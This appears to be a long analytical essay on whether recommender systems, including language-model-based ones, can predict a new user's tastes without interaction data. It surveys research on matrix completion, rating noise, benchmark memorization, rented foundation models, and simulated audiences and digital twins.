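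Determining a newcomer's tastes on 20 factors takes 20 ratings, provided the ratings are exact and the films are different enough. Ratings of 20 sequels to the same film would mostly measure the same thing. So in this model, a reasoner with perfect knowledge of films would still need the newcomer's own ratings, but not those of the other million users, which help to predict hers only by showing what the films are like and which tastes are common.

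The model assumes a small number of factors, which Candès and Recht justify by the common belief that only a few things shape a person's taste. Real tables fit that description only roughly. If people also have quirks that no common factor captures, there is more to learn about each person than the model counts. On the other hand, the count treats each of the newcomer's 20 numbers as completely unknown, when a reasoner may know how tastes are spread across the population and guess that she is somewhere near the middle. That guess might be decent on average, but it would be the same for everyone about whom the reasoner has the same information.

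On a real service nobody has perfect knowledge of the films, so the program must find both sets of numbers from scattered ratings. Candès and Recht proved that, for an n-by-n table with r factors, about a constant times n^1.2 × r × log n randomly placed entries are enough to recover most tables exactly when r is small. Many tables agree with the known entries, and the method picks the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the strengths of its factors. An ordinary optimisation program can find this table, whereas searching directly for the table with the fewest factors is far too slow.

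Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, worked out how far anyone could improve on this. No method can succeed with fewer than 2nr − r² entries, because infinitely many tables would fit them. If the entries fall at random, any method needs on the order of n × r × log n. The logarithm is there because random sampling can miss some users entirely. If a million users give an average of five ratings each, scattered at random, about 6,700 of them will have given none. The average must reach about 14 before the expected number of such users falls below one. Candès and Tao then proved that the nuclear-norm method succeeds with n × r times a power of log n, which is close to the limit when n is enormous. The result is less useful for tables of realistic size. Their general theorem uses the sixth power, and for a million rows (log n)⁶ is already about seven million, so unless the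 unstated constant is tiny, the guarantee requires more entries than the table has cells.

For a newcomer, the lower limits matter more than the guarantees. Candès and Recht point out that if a row of the table has no known entries, one cannot recover it "by any method whatsoever". A newcomer who has rated nothing has such a row. A row with some known entries can also be unrecoverable. If one person loves one film and every other cell in the table is zero, someone who sees a random 90% of the cells will miss that rating one time in ten and have no reason to suspect it exists. Both papers therefore assume that a table's pattern is spread over many rows and columns.

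### People disagree with themselves

The 20 ratings would place a newcomer exactly only if she always gave the same film the same score. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, asked people to rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% gave the same score every time, about half used two different scores, and 15% used three or more.

Researchers call the resulting limit on accuracy the "magic barrier". Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it by treating each rating as the sum of two parts:

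rating = the user's average opinion of the film + noise

The best possible recommender predicts each person's average rating of each film, so its remaining error is all noise. If a viewer gives a film three stars on half of her evenings and four on the rest, the best prediction is 3.5, which is always off by half a star. The usual measure of error is the square root of the average squared miss (root mean square error), which here is 0.5. No recommender can get below that barrier over many evenings, even one trained on everything she has ever watched.

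To estimate the barrier, researchers need people to rate films twice. In 2011, 306 users of the German film site Moviepilot gave 6,299 new opinions on films they had already rated. Said and Bellogín's formula takes half the gap between the old and new scores as the noise. With only two scores, this tends to be too low, because the formula measures deviations from the midpoint, where the squared deviations are smallest, and the user's true average is usually somewhere else. If the noise is independent each time, the estimate is about 70% of the real barrier. Real changes of opinion cause an error in the other direction, because someone who has come to like a film less since 2009 counts as noisy.

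Said and Bellogín list changing taste among the causes of inconsistency, along with mood and the influence of other people. A recommender could predict some of this inconsistency if its data showed that the viewer had had a bad day or that her children were in the room. The barrier therefore applies to recommenders whose only input is who is rating what, and lowering it would require more observations rather than more reasoning about the old ones.

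Some people also rate less consistently than others. Said and Bellogín measure consistency by how much a user's ratings vary within a genre. In one comparison on Moviepilot's 100-point scale, the typical prediction error was about 12 points for the most consistent tenth of users and roughly 29 for users in general. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a user who gives every film 80 counts as perfectly consistent and is easy to predict.

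Near the barrier, it is hard to tell even which recommender is best. Jasberg and Sizov compared three recommenders, one of them ideal by construction, and rescored them each time people repeated their ratings. The ideal one sometimes came first and sometimes last. If a reasoner seems to match a trained system at this level of accuracy, part of the reason may be that the test can no longer measure the difference between them.

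### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem seems to rule out much more than reading a stranger's mind. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many possible worlds in which the first does better on unseen cases as in which the second does. Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from its training and keeping the most accurate. Wolpert's result implies that, over all possible worlds, cross-validation does no better than keeping the least accurate algorithm.

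A tiny case shows why. Suppose the stranger has rated three films out of four, with a like or a dislike for each, and treat all 16 patterns of four verdicts as equally probable. Exactly two patterns fit her first three verdicts. In one she likes the fourth film and in the other she doesn't, so any rule for guessing is right half the time. (The result depends on counting errors as simply right or wrong. Wolpert notes that under other measures, such as squared error, some algorithms do have an advantage in advance.)

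The theorem can't show that task-specific data beat reasoning, because neither works if all patterns are equally probable. In the example, the stranger had already supplied three ratings, and they were useless. Under the same assumption, Netflix's recommender would do no better than a coin toss, even with twenty years of viewing records.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that our world is nothing like most of the possible worlds the theorem averages over. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all random data are incompressible, and the chance that a random string can be shortened by even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000. Almost all of the possible worlds therefore have no pattern. Real data sets compress well, which the researchers showed by using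 trained neural networks to compress the labels in a range of them.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that the patterns in quite different subjects have something in common. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned the rows into small images, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove bounds on their errors. The researchers attribute this to a general preference for simple patterns, which they also found in language models, including untrained ones.

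This supports Solomonoff induction's built-in preference for simplicity, though that preference remains an assumption. Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, concluded that anyone who extends a pattern beyond the known cases relies on an assumption about the physical universe, which is close to Hume's view. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* makes a related point about learners that start with helpful assumptions, which are a form of built-in knowledge and must have a source.

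The preference for simple patterns also does little to help predict the stranger's tastes. The table of a million users is very simple by this standard, since 20 million numbers can replace 10 billion. But even a reasoner that correctly assumed 20 factors would still lack the 20 numbers that describe the stranger.

### What thinking does add

The rules of chess fit on a page, and all of chess strategy follows from them. The data processing inequality therefore has the odd implication that someone who knows the rules learns nothing, in Shannon's sense, from a lifetime of study. By the same measure, mathematicians learn nothing by proving theorems from axioms they already had. Finzi and colleagues discuss the example of AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game and a short training program. It ended up with megabytes of knowledge about how to play, so it clearly gained information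 that Shannon's measure does not count.

Their explanation is that Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see all the consequences of the rules at once. Observers with limited computing power have to work those consequences out, so a fact that follows from what they know can be as uncertain to them as one that doesn't. For example, the shortest route through a list of cities follows from the map, but finding it can take an enormous amount of computation.

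Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit. Out of all the programs that can make their predictions within the limit, take the one that minimises:

(length of the program) + (average bits needed to record the data, using the program's predictions)

Epiplexity is the length of that best program, and it measures how much structure an observer with limited time can find in the data. The other term, time-bounded entropy, measures the part that still looks random to that observer. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number into a long string of digits. Its output has very little epiplexity and a great deal of time-bounded entropy. If the standard assumptions of cryptography hold, no practical program can tell that output from coin flips, even though a short calculation produced every digit.

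To test the difference, they trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. The model was given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, which the starting row and the rule determine completely. Under rule 15, the model soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30, it made no progress. Under rule 54, it kept improving with more computing power and learned more structure as it did. Shannon's measure of uncertainty, given the starting row and the rule, is zero in all three cases.

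This is the best objection to applying the data processing inequality to real reasoners, and I can't think of a reply that saves the naive version of that argument.

A reasoner that has read a great deal about films may be able to draw conclusions from that reading that nobody has drawn before, if it thinks for longer.

Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows the limit of this. They ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. The model had to predict the final row one cell at a time, and was given each correct answer before predicting the next. With h cells hidden, its total error fell to h bits and stayed there, because the visible cells were consistent with 2^h equally likely starting rows. With enough computing power, the model could learn to use each revealed cell of the final row to rule out some of these starting rows and so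 predict later cells. The computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

A stranger's tastes are like the hidden cells. For a reasoner with limited time, the uncertainty about what she wants has two parts:

total uncertainty = what an unlimited reasoner would still not know + what this one has not yet worked out

More thought reduces only the second part. The first part is the ordinary conditional entropy, which no forecast can get below on average because none does better than the true probabilities.

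Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a reader who reaches the page of a murder mystery where the detective names the criminal. If the clues are fair, a good enough reader can work out the name. A reasoner may be able to work out partly how films relate to one another in the same way, since reviews, scripts and decades of argument contain many clues about which films appeal to the same people. But on opening night the stranger has left almost no clues about herself. If she wrote two sentences about her favourite films, a strong reasoner might place her in a narrower group where 75% like the film, compared with 60% of everyone with her profile. Its predictions would then be right more often, but it would have to see what people watched to identify the remaining quarter.

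## How well do models recommend when they have no interaction data?

Even a little information about a new user helps a recommender. To measure how much, Kusano and colleagues took 500 users from each of their data sets and hid the three items each user had chosen most recently. The score is again the share of those three items that a model puts in its top ten out of 50, and random guessing gives 0.20. The films came from MovieLens, a site where people rate films for research, the jobs from a recruitment contest, and the other items from Amazon reviews.

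The researchers compared embedding models and language models with keyword matching, which ranks items by the words they share with the user's text. The embedding models compare a user's list of numbers, x, with an item's, y, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (x · y) ÷ (length of x × length of y)

Here x · y is the same entry-by-entry sum used for the match in matrix factorization. The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. If the user has liked several items, a candidate's score is its average similarity to them. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead receives all 50 candidates at once and outputs its top ten in order.

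The table shows the share of hidden items that each method found. The embedding column gives the best result from seven models in each row, which slightly overstates that method's performance.

| What the model sees | What it ranks | Keyword matching | Best embedding model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, occupation | MovieLens films | 0.202 | 0.247 | 0.269 |
| Profile without work history | Jobs | 0.321 | 0.408 | 0.283 |
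| Profile with work history | Jobs | 0.423 | 0.521 | 0.381 |
| One liked film | MovieLens films | 0.388 | 0.465 | 0.391 |
| One earlier job choice | Jobs | 0.414 | 0.511 | 0.363 |
| One film | Amazon films | 0.367 | 0.560 | 0.399 |
| One music item | Amazon films | 0.249 | 0.416 | 0.265 |

### How much the description says about the person

Age, gender and occupation reveal very little about taste in films. GPT-4.1's score of 0.269 means that it found an average of 0.81 of each user's three hidden films, compared with 0.60 by chance. Even that gain may have nothing to do with the profile, because GPT-4.1's training text contains enough information about which films are famous that it could beat chance by picking those for every user. Kusano and colleagues did not include a list of popular titles in the comparison, which would have helped to settle this.

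Knowing one film the user liked helps much more. With it, the embedding model scored 0.465, or 1.4 of the three hidden films. Keyword matching reached 0.388, even though many of the MovieLens descriptions are only a title and genre, about ten tokens long. Much of what a liked film reveals may therefore be as simple as a preference for a genre such as horror.

The job results are the most encouraging for a reasoner without interaction data. A job-seeker's profile can include a degree, a major, years of experience and a list of previous positions. With all of that, the best embedding model scored 0.521 before seeing any of the person's job choices, about as well as it did from one earlier choice. A work history is a strong clue to what someone will apply for next, whereas few people's film tastes follow from their occupation.

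The rows cover different people, so small gaps between them mean little. For each setting, the researchers drew a new sample of users who had at least three more interactions than the model would see. A test with ten liked items therefore covers only people with 13 or more, who may be easier or harder to predict than casual users. The job-seekers in the second row have no work history in their profiles, while those in the third row do. Some of the gap between 0.408 and 0.521 may therefore arise because experienced workers apply for more predictable jobs.

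When Kusano and colleagues increased the number of liked items from none to ten, every method improved. GPT-4.1 overtook the older embedding models at ten items but stayed behind the best ones.

Given one item from another domain, the best embedding model scored 0.416 on films when the item was music and 0.409 when it was a book. Films were less help in predicting the other two, with scores of 0.332 on music and 0.321 on books. A new film service could therefore ask a newcomer for a favourite album or novel. The answer would still be an observation of that newcomer, but she could give it before she had watched anything.

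### General ability and recommending

GPT-4.1 scored below the best embedding model in every row of the table except the first, and below keyword matching in all three job tests, even though it can write essays and computer programs and an embedding model can't. Two Alibaba models of the same size provide an even clearer comparison. Averaged over the three tests that used only profiles, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.392, while Qwen3-8B, its text-writing counterpart, scored 0.114.

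A model that named ten valid candidates at random would have scored about 0.20, so Qwen3-8B probably had a more basic problem than misjudging taste. It may often have failed to return a usable list. Job advertisements in this data set often exceed 500 tokens, so a prompt containing 50 of them is very long. But length does not fully explain the results. With ten candidates instead of 50, GPT-4.1 caught up with the best embedding models on profiles alone, yet still fell behind when the models were given a liked item.

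Except in the MovieLens profile test, GPT-4.1 beat Qwen3-Embedding-8B for fewer than a quarter of the users in each data set, so it wasn't simply suited to a different kind of user.

The researchers then combined the two methods. They asked GPT-4.1 to turn each user's description into ten search queries, such as "entry level economics jobs", and gave these to the embedding models. GPT-4.1 could elaborate on the description but couldn't add facts about the user. The queries improved the weakest embedding model's profile-only results by nearly 50%, but many of the other models gained less than 5%. With one or three liked items, almost every version of the technique lowered the scores.

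Embedding models have an advantage because they are trained to match one text with another. The strongest ones here learned from query-document pairs written by language models, so they contain some of a language model's knowledge in a form suited to comparing texts.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Kusano and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Current models would surely handle a list of 50 items better. They might be much better at recommending jobs, because a careful reader can infer a lot from a work history. They have less room to improve when they know only a person's age, gender and occupation.

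### Against recommenders with training data

*Benchmark Leakage Trap* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) compared recommenders built on the same language model, Vicuna-7B, with and without training on interaction data. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a recommender ranks a randomly chosen item the user liked above a randomly chosen one the user didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. On MovieLens, the untrained version scored 0.56 and the six trained ones scored between 0.70 and 0.74. On Amazon books, the untrained version scored 0.55 and the trained ones between 0.72 and 0.82. Vicuna-7B is now a weak model, so the size of the gap is out of date. But the comparison holds general ability fixed, and on both datasets training on interactions took the model from slightly better than guessing to useful.

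A recommender might instead learn from other services' customers. In *RecBase*, Zhou, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 35 million user histories from 15 data sets and tested it on eight others. To make different kinds of items comparable, such as films and shoes, they first converted each item's description into a code of four numbers, each with 2,048 possible values, so that items with similar descriptions got similar codes. The model then learned to predict the next code in a person's history, much as a language model predicts the next word.

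The larger version of RecBase averaged an AUC of 0.606 on the unseen data sets. The best ordinary language model, Mistral, averaged 0.594 with more than five times as many parameters, though it outperformed RecBase on films and hotels. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.532, but it could answer only yes or no for each item, which left most items tied. None of these averages is impressive, especially since the models had about 15 items of each test user's history.

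Zhou and colleagues then trained the smaller version on data from five of the test services. Its AUC rose from 0.745 to 0.917 on Steam, a shop for computer games, and from 0.535 to 0.622 on MovieLens, but by only 0.02 on MicroLens, a short-video data set. So training on a service's own records usually helped much more than training on behaviour recorded elsewhere, which helped a little.

*Leveraging Language Semantics for Collaborative Filtering with TextGCN and TextGCN-MLP* (Chernov, Wahab and Novitskij, 2025) makes it possible to separate the contributions of text and behaviour. An OpenAI embedding model first turns each item's title alone into a list of numbers. A user's list is the average of the lists for the items that user has already bought or reviewed. Ranking items by their similarity to this average uses no one else's behaviour.

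TextGCN adds the behaviour of other customers without any training. It draws a network that connects each user with that user's items, then repeatedly mixes each item's numbers with those of its users, and each user's with those of their items. Two novels with unrelated titles move closer together if the same people bought both. TextGCN-MLP goes further and trains a small neural network on the result. The table shows the share of each user's hidden items that appeared in the top 20, out of the whole catalogue:

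| Recommender | Uses other customers' behaviour | Films | Games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of titles | No | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.043 |
| Matrix factorization | Yes, with training | 0.057 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| LightGCN (a later method without text) | Yes, with training | 0.087 | 0.103 | 0.073 |
| TextGCN | Yes, without training | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0.074 |
| TextGCN-MLP | Yes, with training | 0.130 | 0.158 | 0.105 |

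Title similarity did about as well as matrix factorization on films and books, and far better on games, even though it uses no data from other customers. But matrix factorization seems to be a weak baseline here, probably because most Amazon customers leave few reviews. The best trained system found roughly twice as many of the hidden items.

Chernov and colleagues call TextGCN "zero-shot" when they apply it to a new product category, because it has no parameters to train. But it still needs the new shop's records of who bought what. On the film service's opening night there would be no such records, so the network would have no connections and TextGCN would reduce to the method in the first row of the table. Even that method needs a purchase history for the newcomer.

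*Enhance Large Language Models as Recommendation Systems with Collaborative Filtering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to make up for a language model's missing behaviour data with advice from a separate "critic" trained on other people's ratings. The language model suggests ten films, the critic estimates how the user would rate each one, and the language model revises its list. In the paper's worked example, the revised list includes "The Terminator (1984): The Winter Soldier (2014)", a film that doesn't exist, and the critic predicts four stars for it. The language model was again Vicuna-7B, and a current one would be much less likely to invent a film. Like TextGCN, the design takes its knowledge of films from text and its knowledge of audiences from behaviour.

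### Ten ratings of a new film

In *Recommending New Movies*, Pilászy and Tikk (2009) used films from the Netflix Prize to compare how useful ratings and metadata (cast, genre and other catalogue details) are for recommending a film. Matrix factorization had represented each film as a list of numbers based on its ratings. They fitted a formula that estimated these numbers from metadata, using as many as 140,000 features, so that it could also produce them for a film nobody had rated. They found that even ten ratings of a new film were more useful than its metadata. The ratings-based predictor was simple, so the ten ratings presumably helped mainly by showing whether the film was good, which a cast list hardly reveals.

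This result concerns new films, but the stranger is a new user. GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens, found that personalised methods also need some ratings from a new user before they outperform simple averages. On most measures, its best algorithm needed two or three ratings to beat a list sorted by average rating. Another common algorithm needed at least 13 to predict more accurately than the average.

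Descriptions have become much more useful since 2009. Pilászy and Tikk's formula treated a director's name as one feature among thousands. A modern model may have been trained on hundreds of reviews of the director's work, and the title-similarity results suggest how much this background can help. But much of it consists of people's reactions to films they had seen. If a film comes out after the model's training ends, the training data contains no such reactions to it. The model then has only the description and what it learned about similar films, which is closer to what the 2009 formula had. A fair repeat of the old test would use only films released after the model's training ended.

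### Whether the models have seen the answers

Models that score well on old films may have been trained on the test data. The MovieLens ratings file has been public for years, so it could be in the training data of a language model trained on much of the internet. Such a model would have task-specific data.

Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested whether models had memorized MovieLens-1M, a file of a million ratings from 6,040 users. They showed each model a few examples from the file, then gave it a film's ID number and asked for the title. The film can't be worked out from the number alone, so a correct answer is good evidence of memorization. GPT-4o got 81% of the titles right. It also reproduced 17% of the user profiles, including postal codes, and 9% of the interactions.

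GPT-4o also recommended well on this data set, placing at least one hidden film in its top ten for 69% of users, compared with 23% for the best trained recommender. Di Palma and colleagues note that models that remembered more tended to recommend better, and warn that such scores may come from memory.

The paper's figures don't fit this pattern perfectly. Llama-3.3 70B had memorized less than Llama-3.1 70B by all three measures, yet it correctly recommended a film for 59% of users, compared with 51%. Larger models also tend to be better at many things, so a link between memorization and performance doesn't prove that one causes the other. The trained recommenders also did surprisingly badly, with the best of them only about 2.6 times as successful as a random list. Whatever caused that would make GPT-4o look good by comparison even if it had memorized nothing.

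Later work supports the finding about titles more than the one about users. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) found strong signs that Llama models had memorized the films' text, but none that they had memorized the numerical user and rating data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025), three open models were given all but the last of a MovieLens user's interactions and had to name the last one. They succeeded between 0.03% and 0.22% of the time, and some of those successes could have been lucky guesses. They never succeeded on books or beauty products. Neither study tested GPT-4o, which may have memorized more than the open models. The evidence so far suggests that language models have memorized much of the MovieLens catalogue, but probably not many of the individual ratings.

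Even partial leakage of a benchmark into a model's training data can put recommendation methods in the wrong order. Zhang, Peng and colleagues deliberately trained Vicuna-7B on a tenth of a benchmark, including some of its test records, mixed with data from six unrelated sources. They then built the same recommenders on the contaminated model. On MovieLens, one system's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and another's fell from 0.70 to 0.62. On Amazon books, one of the weaker systems overtook the previous leader. They found that relevant leaked data tended to raise scores and irrelevant data tended to lower them.

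To reduce the risk that the embedding model had been trained on the test data, Chernov and colleagues ran their zero-shot tests on Amazon data released in 2023, using a model whose training data ends in September 2021.

### Popularity as second-hand data

A model that has never seen a ratings file can still learn a good deal about what people watch. *Titanic* was a hit because millions of people bought tickets, and journalists, critics and fans then wrote about it. A model trained on that writing has learned from a summary of interaction data. Di Palma and colleagues found some evidence of this. GPT-4o recalled 89% of the titles in the most popular fifth of the catalogue and 64% in the least popular fifth.

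Recommending popular items also scores well in these tests. In Chernov and colleagues' software category, a list of the shop's bestsellers included 3.6% of the hidden items, about 24 times as many as random choice. The best method without training on that category found 9.1%. A language model asked to recommend software could therefore look competent by naming well-known programs. News recommendation has a similar problem, in that many different prompts lead language models to the same popular items. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) examines why this happens and whether memorised text is part of the reason.

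The new film service can legitimately use this kind of knowledge, which would give it a sensible home page on its first evening. But the data came from other companies' customers, so it would be wrong to say the page was produced by reasoning without data about viewers. The method works least well for obscure and recent films, which few people have watched or written about.

Training a language model on a service's own records can lead to another kind of memorisation. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) measures how often a model's top five suggestions include items that other customers bought immediately after something in the user's history. According to *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, which summarises the results, much of the gain from using language models occurs when the right answer is one of these items. Suggesting them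 is a simple form of collaborative filtering, and it depends entirely on having the records.

### Renting the cold start

The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks that companies may soon be able to do without their own records of what users do. In *AI, networks and Mechanical Turks* (2025), he compares large internet services to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside, because their seemingly automatic results depend on people. Amazon's recommendations, for example, come from watching what millions of shoppers do. Amazon can learn from its records that people who buy packing tape often buy bubble wrap, but not why they do. A language model might work out that the customer is moving house and suggest home insurance or broadband, a connection that Amazon's purchase records would probably never reveal.

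If this kind of knowledge is general enough, a start-up could buy it from an AI company instead of building up a user base first, or, as Evans puts it, "rent the cold start." The recommendations would still depend on people's behaviour, but as recorded in centuries of text and other training data.

The title-similarity results give the idea some support. The embedding model that Chernov and colleagues used matched matrix factorization on films and books, and a start-up could rent it from OpenAI. But adding the shop's own purchase network raised the share of hidden items found by 50% to 71%, depending on the category. The start-up could make decent recommendations at first, but it would have a strong reason to collect data.

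Evans also says that a service must still see what "you yourself do". A newcomer has to make enough choices, as painlessly as possible, for the service to see which patterns fit. He mentions Tinder's proposal to learn about people from the photos on their phones. That might work, but it replaces one set of observations with another, more intrusive one. (A company might also ask a language model to play the part of its customers, which raises separate questions about how faithful the imitation is.)

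X would be well placed to rely on a language model's general knowledge if that were enough, since its feed can draw on the technology behind the chatbot Grok. It published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land, and updated it in May. X (2026) describes the ranking model as "Grok-based" and says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. This could suggest that Grok reads the posts and judges which ones a person would enjoy. In fact, X took the design of the neural network from Grok-1 and adapted it to learn from sequences of user engagement. The model receives a history of what someone liked, replied to and shared, and predicts the probability of 15 possible reactions to each new post. The feed then ranks posts by:

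score = sum over all reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X keeps training the model on live engagement data. A separate system handles tasks that require understanding the posts, such as categorizing them and detecting spam.

X already has interaction data, so it is a poor test of whether a start-up without any could use a rented language model instead. It does show that a company with ready access to a language model still considers user behaviour worth learning from. Wiedemann notes in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly contained special treatment for Elon Musk's posts, whereas the new one leaves the selection to a trained model. Reading the code therefore reveals less about what the feed will favour, because the preferences are in the model's learned weights.

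TikTok's American business has made a similar choice for political reasons. In January 2026 its Chinese parent, ByteDance, completed a deal to move the US service into a joint venture with non-Chinese investors. The venture "will retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US users' data, according to the announcement on the website of Silver Lake, one of the investors. Fortune (2026) reported that it would use only US data. The plan keeps the method and refits it to Americans' behaviour. Its purpose is to address fears of Chinese manipulation, and nobody has claimed that it will improve the recommendations. The announcement doesn't establish that the retraining has happened. Four months after the deal, a letter from Senator Markey's office listed the promised retraining among the agreement's "vague safeguards".

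## Can a model simulate the users instead of observing them?

A film service with no viewers could have a language model play ten thousand imaginary subscribers choosing from its catalogue, then train an ordinary recommender on their choices. Those choices would be synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or simulation produces. An established service might use imaginary subscribers more modestly, to test a new home page before any customer sees it.

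The data processing inequality still applies, so simulated viewers can't provide any information about real ones that wasn't already in the language model or the descriptions it received. But a simulation might turn the model's general knowledge of people into a table of choices that matrix factorization can use. Whether that works depends on how closely the simulated viewers behave like real ones.

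### Building an imaginary audience

The simulator starts from a persona, a short description such as "a 34-year-old nurse with two children". A prompt describes a situation, such as looking at five film titles, and the model generates what this person would do. Each response counts as one observation, and averaging the responses across many personas gives a prediction for the whole audience.

Asking a model to play personas can make its predictions worse than asking it about people in general. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used headlines from Upworthy, a news site that tested several headlines per article on its visitors between 2013 and 2015. A panel of ten demographic personas, all played by GPT-4.1, ranked the winning headline first in 42% of 188 tests. When the same model answered as a generic reader the same number of times, it ranked the winner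 first in 62%. A Gemini model showed a similar gap. In a less careful comparison on Reddit posts, the panel picked more winners, so the problem may be these ten personas rather than personas in general.

Prompt details that should be irrelevant can also change a model's answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked the same model the same questions through two software interfaces, and the answers matched only 64% to 79% of the time.

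Simulated users' responses tend to be too uniform and too well informed. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared three waves of its American survey with simulated respondents played by Claude Opus 4.6. On nearly half of the questions, there was at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose. In the simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the World Cup and 98% of Americans could name a right that the First Amendment guarantees. The real figures were 43% and 52%. A film service that trained on such responses might overestimate how much horror fans' tastes overlap and how easy people are to please. In a study by Liang Chen that Jung and An cite, simulated customers put up half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

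Averaging more responses helps only if their errors differ. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had language models predict which version of a web page would win a real test. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, models with different prompts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.88, but with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. A panel of 16 votes was worth about two independent ones. The usual formula for this is:

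effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between them. Two effective votes out of 16 imply a ρ of about 0.47. With that much correlation, a panel of a million would still be worth only 2.1 votes.

### Predicting averages

Simulated audiences look best when the task is to predict the result of an experiment. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. In a typical experiment of this sort, some people read a persuasive message, others don't, and everyone answers the same question. GPT-4 played participants in each group, and the researchers calculated:

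predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average without it

GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results.

A simulation can misjudge people's opinions and still predict the results of an experiment. Pew Research Center found that its simulated answers were off by an average of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions. The simulation put approval of President Trump at 46% when it was 34%, and the share of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres at 3% when it was 25%. But an experiment depends only on the difference between two averages, and subtraction removes any error they share. Suppose a message moves real people from 3.0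 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, and simulated people from 4.0 to 4.4. The simulation starts a full point too high and doubles the effect, but it gets the direction right. If it doubles every effect, it also ranks the messages in the right order.

In one study, GPT-4 did roughly this, simulating people instead of observing them. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, which covers the later version of the study in *Nature*, the model overestimated effects about twofold, and human forecasters also tend to overestimate them. It was much less accurate on a second set of 15 large studies, although expert forecasters did about as badly there.

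A recommender also needs to know which people a film will please, and simulations are weaker at this kind of question. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Personal taste involves many interactions, since a scene that delights one viewer can make another stop watching.

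### Predicting individuals

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, opinions and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies on the same people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

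On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. So nearly all of the apparent accuracy came from predicting how people in general answer. Across outcomes, the correlation between people's scores and their twins' scores averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones.

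The averages were not very precise either. The twins' mean missed the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, and a random sample of n people typically misses by 1/√n standard deviations. Peng and colleagues therefore equate the twins to a survey of about ten people. (Solving 1/√n = 0.35 gives eight.)

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, particularly in a revised version that uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also filled in questionnaires and repeated them two weeks later. The table shows how often each method matched a person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

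| Basis for the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, plus training on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographics, one of the strongest models available barely beat giving everyone the same answer. Given the interviews and surveys, it closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's consistency in their own answers. Those interviews are data about the people whose answers the model had to predict, so this is no evidence that a model can simulate people without observing them. It does suggest that a good reasoner can infer a lot from what it observes. The interviews contained the answer to only about one question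 in ten, but gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

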